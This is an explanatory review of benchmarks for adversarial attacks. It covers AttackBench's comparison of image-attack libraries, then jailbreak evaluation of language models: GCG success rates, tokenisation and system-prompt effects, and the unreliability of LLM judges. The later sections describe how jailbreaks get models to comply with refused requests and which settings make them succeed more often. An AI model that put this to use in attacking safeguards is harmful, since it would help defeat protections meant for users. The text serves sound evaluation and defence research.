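The six libraries are Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib (*Adversarial Library*). Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, who also co-wrote AttackBench, wrote AdvLib for PyTorch. Cinà and colleagues added the attack designers' own code where it was available. The total of 102 implementations counts an attack once for each norm, so AdvLib's version of Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) counts four times.

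Five of the models classify CIFAR-10 images. They include an undefended network, a network with the k-WTA defence (which masks gradients), and a strong adversarially trained network by Wang and colleagues. The four ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. Each attack ran on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images or on 5,000 ImageNet images.

Cinà and colleagues limited each attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. Limiting steps would have been unfair because some attacks query the model several times per step. PGD can take about 1,000 steps within this limit. Every attack kept its default settings except Carlini and Wagner's, which takes 10,000 steps by default in most versions and had to fit its search within the limit.

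In a longer version of *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain how they stopped the attacks without editing their code. A wrapper around the model counts the queries for each image. Once an image has used its 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest adversarial change it has seen, so PGD's score doesn't suffer when it returns its last point instead of its best. An evaluator who calls the same PGD directly gets only the last point. A high AttackBench score therefore shows that the search works, but the library may still return a worse image than the best one it found.

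AttackBench compares attacks by the smallest change they find, so fixed-budget attacks needed a search procedure. For L∞, the procedure first runs the attack with ε = 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap between them. Each image gets ten runs. If the smallest budget that works is 5/255, the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. The six remaining runs narrow the gap from 4/255 to about 0.06/255. But each run can use only 200 queries, or about 100 PGD steps.

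### From a curve to a score

AttackBench plots robust accuracy against perturbation budget for each attack and model. A better attack makes the curve fall faster, which leaves a smaller area under it. Cinà and colleagues compare this area with the area for a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image.

The score for one attack on one model, called local optimality, is

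$$\mathrm{LO} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on normal images, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest perturbation budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the curves of the tested attack and the best attack, measured from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. An attack that never fools the model on a correctly classified image leaves the curve flat, so $A$ equals $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ and the score is 0. An attack that matches the best one on every image scores 1.

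Suppose a model has a normal accuracy of 0.9, $\varepsilon_0$ is 1.0, and the areas are 0.30 for the best attack and 0.45 for the tested one. The score is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1.0 - 0.45}{0.9 \times 1.0 - 0.30} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75.$$

The area is also the average size of the change the attack needed, counting images the model already gets wrong as 0 and failed attacks as $\varepsilon_0$. The tested attack in this example made changes 50% larger than necessary, on average, and still scored 75%.

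The score also depends heavily on the most robust image in the test set, because that image sets $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose the same test has 10,000 images, and both attacks fool the model on all but one of them within a budget of 1.0. If both need a change of 10 for the last image, each area grows by at most 0.001, but $\varepsilon_0$ rises to 10 and the score rises from 75% to about 98%. This doesn't change the order of these two attacks on a single model, but it makes scores from different models hard to compare. AttackBench's final ranking uses the plain average of those scores, called global optimality.

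### The leading attacks

These are the attacks with the highest global optimality for each norm:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, both 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks. DDN enlarges or shrinks its own budget as it runs, which does the work of the ten-run search within a single run. APGD was designed for a fixed budget, but it competes well with the minimum-norm attacks once the search procedure is added.

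Cinà and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new defences with different attacks from the ones they normally use. Their results hardly support this for L∞, the most common threat model. Targeted APGD and ordinary APGD ranked in the top two on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack already contains both. The advice is more useful for L0, which standard AutoAttack doesn't cover, and for anyone still relying on DeepFool or a single run of FGSM. No attack scored 100% in any norm, so combining several still helps.

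Nearly all the leading attacks set their step size independently of the gradient's magnitude, and every first-placed attack reduces its step size as it runs. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's findings on PGD's fixed step size. But the pattern is only a correlation, since the attacks differ in many other ways, and there are exceptions. Foolbox's Basic Iterative Method, which uses a fixed step size, came third in L∞ on CIFAR-10 with a score of 94.6%.

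Several of the leading attacks come from AttackBench's authors. Rony was the lead author on DDN, Cinà on σ-zero and Maura Pintor on FMN, and AdvLib supplied many of the best implementations. This overlap is a reason to look closely at the benchmark's rules, but the adversarial examples are easy to check and the code is public. The 2,000-query limit is a more practical concern. Papers on several of these attacks had already used that budget, so the attacks' default settings suit it.

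AdvLib's PGD also ran much faster than Foolbox's. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it took 261 seconds, compared with 727 for Foolbox, with the same number of queries. Only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch. The search procedure needs this because the attack succeeds at 1/255 on some images but not others.

### One attack, very different scores

The gaps between versions of one attack were often larger than the gaps between different attacks:

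| Attack | Test | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | CIFAR-10, L1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| APGD | ImageNet, L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| APGD | ImageNet, L∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |
| EAD | CIFAR-10, L1 | Foolbox, 70.0% | ART, 53.3% |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10, L2 | Foolbox, 40.6% | ART, 32.3% |

Cinà and colleagues read the code to find out why ART's APGD did so badly in L1. ART restarts the attack five times by default, while the original code runs it once. At 100 steps per run, five restarts can use 1,000 queries on a single value of ε, so the search reaches the query limit after two values instead of ten. In L1 the search begins at ε = 10. If the attack succeeds at 10 and 5, the search may have no queries left to try 2.5.

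If that is the whole explanation, ART's code isn't faulty. Five restarts make an attack stronger when the evaluator has chosen one ε and has enough compute, which is how most people use APGD. They are a disadvantage here only because AttackBench divides a small number of queries among many values of ε.

But restarts probably aren't the whole explanation, because ART uses the same default in L∞, where its APGD averaged 77.5%. The query counts don't quite fit that explanation either. On Wang and colleagues' network in L1, ART's version used about 1,580 queries per image and the original about 1,850, so ART's version must have stopped early on some images. It also made more than two forward passes for every backward pass, so it computed only 482 gradients per image, compared with the original's 915. It scored 3% on that network, while ART's single-step attack scored 22%, so it failed one of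 the basic sanity checks from 2019, which is that an iterative attack shouldn't do worse than a single-step one.

The two versions may not be the same algorithm. The original code's entry is APGD-L1, a later variant with steps redesigned for the L1 norm, while ART's entry is plain APGD. Cinà and colleagues explain in the longer version of their paper that the textbook L1 step changes only one pixel value at a time, which works poorly when pixels can't go below 0 or above 1. APGD-L1 changes many values at once. If ART's version lacks the redesign, it would do badly in L1 with any number of restarts. Rerunning it with one restart would show how much each difference matters.

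The suggested cause of the ImageNet gap is instead the loss, which is cross-entropy by default in the original APGD and DLR in AdvLib. Croce and Hein's retests showed that the loss can matter this much, but on CIFAR-10 the two versions scored almost the same in both L2 and L∞. Something about the ImageNet models or the setup must make the loss matter more there, and Cinà and colleagues didn't test the loss separately. The L2 figure is also uncertain, because the table of leading attacks groups the original code with AdvLib at 95.9%, while the text gives the original 36.2%.

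RobustBench's ImageNet results come from the original code, but with both losses and a single ε, so the 36.2% figure doesn't discredit them even if it is right.

Some versions simply waste queries. The original FAB code and ART's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack need the gradient of the gap between two class scores, and compute it with two backward passes, one for each score. A single pass is enough because

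$$\nabla z_i - \nabla z_j = \nabla(z_i - z_j).$$

With a budget of 2,000 queries, an attack that makes one forward and two backward passes per step gets 666 steps, compared with 1,000 for an attack that makes one of each. ART's EAD made about five backward passes for each forward pass, which left it with around 330 steps. The adversarial examples are still valid, and an evaluator with plenty of time could let these implementations run longer.

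### Defaults that suit one kind of model

PGD in L∞ shows how much a default setting can depend on the model. These are the local optimality scores on two of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Version of PGD | Undefended network | Wang and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| torchattacks | 88.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepRobust | 86.0% | 97.9% |
| ART | 77.4% | 96.8% |

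The three libraries that did worst on the undefended network did best on the robust one. Step size probably explains this, at least for torchattacks. An undefended network often fails after a change of 1/255 or less, and the library's fixed step of 2/255 is then larger than the whole perturbation budget. The same step is a sensible size against a robust network. On these results, an evaluator testing a defence at 8/255 would lose nothing by choosing torchattacks, despite its lower average score.

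Foolbox has implementations among both the best and the worst. Its DDN shared first place in L2, and its EAD was in the top five for L1. But its Brendel-Bethge attack was among the five worst in L1, L2 and L∞, with scores between 31% and 38%, even though Foolbox holds the reference implementation of that attack.

In L2, the attack fooled the models on only 38% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change, so the run itself went wrong. It averaged 624 forward passes but only 36 backward passes, which suggests that it spent most of its time searching for a starting image. Its designers had supplied real images as starting points, but AttackBench gives an attack only the model, the image and its label, so it had to find its own starting point and apparently often couldn't. The low scores show the risk of running this attack with its defaults, but they are weak evidence of how well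 it follows the boundary from a good start.

### Crashes and runs that never began

Cinà and colleagues say that they found five programming errors, but the conference paper describes only three. The longer version lists five problems:

- The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes if the starting images don't all fool the model.
- DeepFool in torchattacks crashes on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes. This presumably means the last class, since ten classes normally have the numbers 0 to 9.
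- FAB in torchattacks has no code for the L1 norm and crashes if the user asks for it.
- FMN in Foolbox can crash in L0 when it projects the image back into the budget.
- JSMA in ART has no untargeted version.

The last of these is a missing feature, not an error. The conference paper leaves out only this item and the FAB crash.

The torchattacks crashes almost certainly remain, because the library's code last changed in 2023 and Cinà and colleagues first reported the problems in 2024. Foolbox's last release, 3.3.4, came out in the first half of 2024, so its date doesn't show whether it fixed FMN. Anyone who needs FMN for L0 can use AdvLib's version or the original, which together ranked second for that norm.

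Some failures in AttackBench are harder to notice than a crash, because the run ended almost at once but still received a respectable score. On Wang and colleagues' network, APGD from torchattacks made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its 7.6% success rate presumably comes from images that the network already misclassified. By the formula it should have scored about 0, but the longer version lists its score as 63.2%. FGSM, which fooled the same network on 91.7% of images, scored lower, at 60.3%.

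When Cinà and colleagues gave the same APGD code one image at a time, it scored 98.5%, level with the original and AdvLib implementations. The fault therefore lies in how torchattacks handles a batch or how it interacts with AttackBench's wrapper. The conference paper's lists of best and worst attacks omit the failed run, but readers of the detailed tables should check the success rate and number of queries before trusting a middling score.

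### The best of the attacks tried

AttackBench compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which is only as strong as the attacks tested. For L0, there were only six implementations of five attacks. σ-zero found the smallest change for most images, so it was judged largely against its own results. Its score of 98.4% means that the other four attacks rarely beat it, but the true smallest changes could still be much smaller. A high score is better evidence of a near-optimal attack for L2, where 42 implementations were tested.

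The problem is probably worst for k-WTA. AttackBench includes only attacks that use gradients, so it leaves out Square Attack, which did best against this defence in AutoAttack. Even an attack that scores 93% on k-WTA may therefore be far from the true minimum.

Averages can also hide an attack's failure on such a model. ALMA, another minimum-norm attack from AdvLib, scored 97% in L1 on the undefended network and 96% on Wang and colleagues' network, but 17% on k-WTA. The original FAB code's score fell from about 85% to 10%. If a defence is suspected of masking its gradients, results on k-WTA are a better basis for choosing an attack than the overall ranking.

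### Counts, updates and the leaderboard

Both versions of the paper report 815 experiments but describe only 650. Testing 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models makes 510, and testing 35 on four ImageNet models makes another 140. Neither version accounts for the other 165. The mismatch doesn't affect any attack's score, but it makes the study look larger than the one described.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise the same results without adding new experiments. They focus more on regulation, noting that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. A certificate based on evidence from a weak attack could be worthless. They advise auditing an implementation before using it. Their summary attributes the 90.9% score for APGD in L1 to AdvLib, but the conference paper attributes it to the original code, and the detailed tables support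 the conference paper. AdvLib's five scores average about 81%.

Cinà and colleagues promised to keep an online leaderboard up to date. Adding a new attack requires only that attack's results, because the organisers can recalculate everyone's scores from the stored curves. If the new attack finds smaller perturbations than any earlier attack, the older attacks' scores fall even though their code hasn't changed, so a quoted score should include its date. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tune an attack to the public test images, or even store the answers in its code, and suggest a hidden test set as a check.

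*AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, rewrites the benchmark as a Python package, which had reached version 1.0.9 by June 2026 and still linked to the leaderboard. It adds another library, Advertorch, and a newer attack, SuperDeepFool. But it doesn't list σ-zero, the leading L0 attack, among its supported attacks, and it marks DeepRobust's DeepFool as not yet working. The package alone therefore can't yet reproduce the whole 2025 comparison.

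## Attack toolboxes for language models: the same problem with a less certain measure of success

AttackBench could compare image attacks because success is easy to check. The classifier either mislabels the image within the budget or it doesn't. Attacks on language models have no such test. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Evaluators report the attack success rate, the share of these requests for which the attack gets a harmful reply, but somebody has to decide which replies are harmful.

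The perturbation budget has no obvious equivalent either. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a user can type almost anything, so it makes little sense to limit how far an attack may move from the original prompt. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers haven't agreed on another measure of how hard a model is to break. Researchers usually rank models by how often a set of known attacks succeeds. Without a budget, evaluators also lose sanity checks such as the unbounded attack, because nobody knows in advance whether any prompt will make a particular language model comply.

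Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and a harmful reply the second. Because having people read thousands of replies is expensive, evaluators usually rely on another language model, called a judge, to classify each reply as harmful or not.

A correctly run image attack can only overstate robustness. But the judge that scores a language model's replies can miss harmful ones and flag harmless ones, so the measured success rate may be too low or too high even if the attack's code has no errors.

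### Errors that AdversariaLLM corrects

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, gave researchers common sets of requests and fixed ways to score the replies. Many groups still wrote their own attack code, and the shared tools had errors. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, with 12 attacks and a companion package, JudgeZoo, that contains 13 judges. The developers corrected several mistakes in how earlier tools prepare text for a model.

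One of these involved the whitespace token that begins every Llama 2 reply. Attack code that ignores this token works with a slightly different token sequence from the model's. When Beyer and colleagues tested GCG, a widely used automated attack, it succeeded 63% of the time with the error and 91% without it. *AdversariaLLM* reports a gain of up to 28% from all its tokenisation fixes together, which matches this 28-point difference, so the whitespace token may account for most of that gain.

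Settings that aren't mistakes can matter too. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests, changing the chat template (the standard text that software puts around a user's message), the filter for invalid tokens and the precision of the model's weights:

| Chat template | Token filter | Weights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | GCG's own | 16-bit | 78% |
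| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system prompt | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Leaving out the system prompt, the developer's opening instructions to the model, had by far the largest effect. Among the other settings, a difference of a few points on 100 requests may be due to chance. The paper's 14-point figure for the effect of 8-bit weights compares 71% with 85%, but the 85% run also used a different template. With the same template and filter, the drop was only 6 points.

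Another error could make an attack look too strong. Some attacks work directly on tokens, but a real user can only send text, and some token sequences can't come from any text because the tokenizer would merge neighbouring tokens. A success with such a sequence falls outside the threat model. Earlier tools checked only the attack's own part of the prompt for these sequences, while AdversariaLLM checks the whole conversation. It rejected 56.4% of 750,000 candidate prompts, compared with 54.7% for the older filter. The difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs. The paper doesn't report how many apparent successes were invalid.

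AdversariaLLM also replaces the standard function for generating several replies at once, which often gave different text from generating them one at a time, even with randomness switched off. Averaged over six models, replies matched the one-at-a-time version for 56 tokens instead of 22, though one model did slightly worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports that 71% of 256-token replies matched completely, up from 19%. That is hard to reconcile with its table, which gives an average match of only 53 tokens for that model.

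The toolbox saves every token the model receives, because some templates insert the current date and so change daily. It mainly covers models with public weights and can't yet test defences added around a model, such as a filter.

### Counting replies and computation

A limit on queries, like AttackBench's, can mislead for language models because queries differ so much in how much computation they take. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per model parameter per token, and a backward pass takes four. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a forward pass over 100 tokens therefore takes about 1.6 trillion operations and one over 1,000 tokens takes about 16 trillion, but each counts as one query.

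AdversariaLLM therefore records queries, running time and arithmetic operations, and separates the computation used to find a prompt from the computation used to generate replies to it. The separation matters because the balance between the two differs from attack to attack. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, one search step used as much computation as generating between 35 and 392 replies, depending on the attack.

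The number of replies per request can change the success rate even more than the choice of attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The new attack had 392 replies per request and needed only one success, while GCG had a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

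$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%.$$

The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better.

Model rankings can also change with the number of replies counted per request. When Beyer and colleagues counted one reply, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, it succeeded on 87% and 79%, so Gemma went from looking safer to looking less safe. The second gap could be due to chance, since there were only 100 requests, but Gemma no longer had a clear advantage.

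Extra replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless replies about 39% of the time. By default, AdversariaLLM evaluates an attack at every step instead of only at the end. Checking every step corrects the last-point error in image attacks, but with an imperfect judge it can add false successes.

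### How a judge can reorder the results

A judge has two error rates. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. If the evaluator judges one reply per request, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that equal judge accuracy isn't enough for a fair comparison. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models. The judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it flags 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

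Something similar happened in a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Beyer and colleagues reanalysed in their paper on safety evaluations. Automated judging put the two models' rates of safe behaviour at about 88% and 79%, a highly statistically significant difference. Human checking put them at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

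Beyer and colleagues also ran two popular judges on 5.27 million replies. The gap between the judges' estimates of attack success varied widely, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. JudgeZoo makes it easier for two groups to use exactly the same judge, and warns them if their settings differ from the original. But if that judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another, both groups will get the same wrong ranking.

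### Judges against 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured these errors directly. The researchers used AdversariaLLM to run five attacks on four models, with 100 requests from HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged replies as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed on whether the reply was harmful in 95% of cases.

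Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, people judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently because two percentages were swapped. If the counts are right, StrongREJECT was wrong about most of the replies it flagged.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption. HarmBench's judge scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's. Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't help much, nor did combining judges. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

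These near-chance figures don't apply to all replies, because the test left out everything StrongREJECT had considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. If 90% of replies are obvious refusals that a judge always gets right, and it gets 55% of the others right, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. This may be why earlier validation studies found such high agreement with people. But a success rate depends on the replies that a judge flags as harmful, so the hard cases matter most. Some disagreements may also come from different definitions, because the human labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its information was wrong.

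*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. This reversed the order of attacks in the paper's main example. Best-of-N, which generates a very large number of replies, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

### Correcting a 40% success rate

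Suppose an evaluator tests an attack on 100 requests, with one reply each. The judge flags 40 replies, and its precision is 60%. The expected number of real successes among them is

$$40 \times 0.6 = 24,$$

so the corrected success rate is 24%. If another attack scores 60% but the judge's precision on its replies is only 30%, its corrected rate is 18%, and the attack that looked weaker is ahead.

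The correction can only lower a success rate, because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. Say there were six of those:

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Harmless | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The true rate is then 30%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing that accounts for both kinds of error:

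$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of harmful and harmless replies the judge gets right (24/30, or 0.8, and 54/70, or about 0.771, respectively). The result is 0.171/0.571, or 30%.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from replies that people have labelled, including some that the judge considered safe. This adds a lot of uncertainty. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled replies, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for this example, twice the margin of the uncorrected figure. Even with unlimited test requests, the margin would be about 11 points, which is larger than many published differences between attacks.

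The labels may also not carry over to another model or attack. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify using one labelled set for several models, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests a simpler safeguard of collecting several flagged replies for each request. If each of three replies independently has a 60% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 93.6%. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that misreads one reply to a request may well misread the others. Multiplying by precision would understate success here, because it treats each request as having only one flagged reply.

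### Newer benchmarks and remaining errors

Coding agents have made shared implementations much faster to build. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 30 published attacks in one framework, which took about 28 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points and largely cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.7 points. The method also favoured high results, because an attack that fell more than 10 points short got another round of repairs, while one that overshot by the same amount did not. Nor does a match show that the published result was right, since Fang and colleagues used the original paper's judge where they could.

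In February, MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published a jailbreak testing method that recommends checking judges separately on each family of attacks. Its first full benchmark followed in October. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports high agreement between labellers on an initial 40 replies, but a single person labelled most of the set used to check the judges. The consortium plans a larger set of labels and a new judge for version 1.1.

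Human labels need checking too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a judge with human labels and found that it had wrongly flagged 10 replies and missed 74 harmful ones, so this judge mostly understated attack success. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 replies without seeing the earlier verdicts, and changed 18 of the human labels. They rechecked only the disagreements, where a changed label always counts in the judge's favour. Any reply on which the judge and the first labeller had made the same mistake still counted as a correct verdict.
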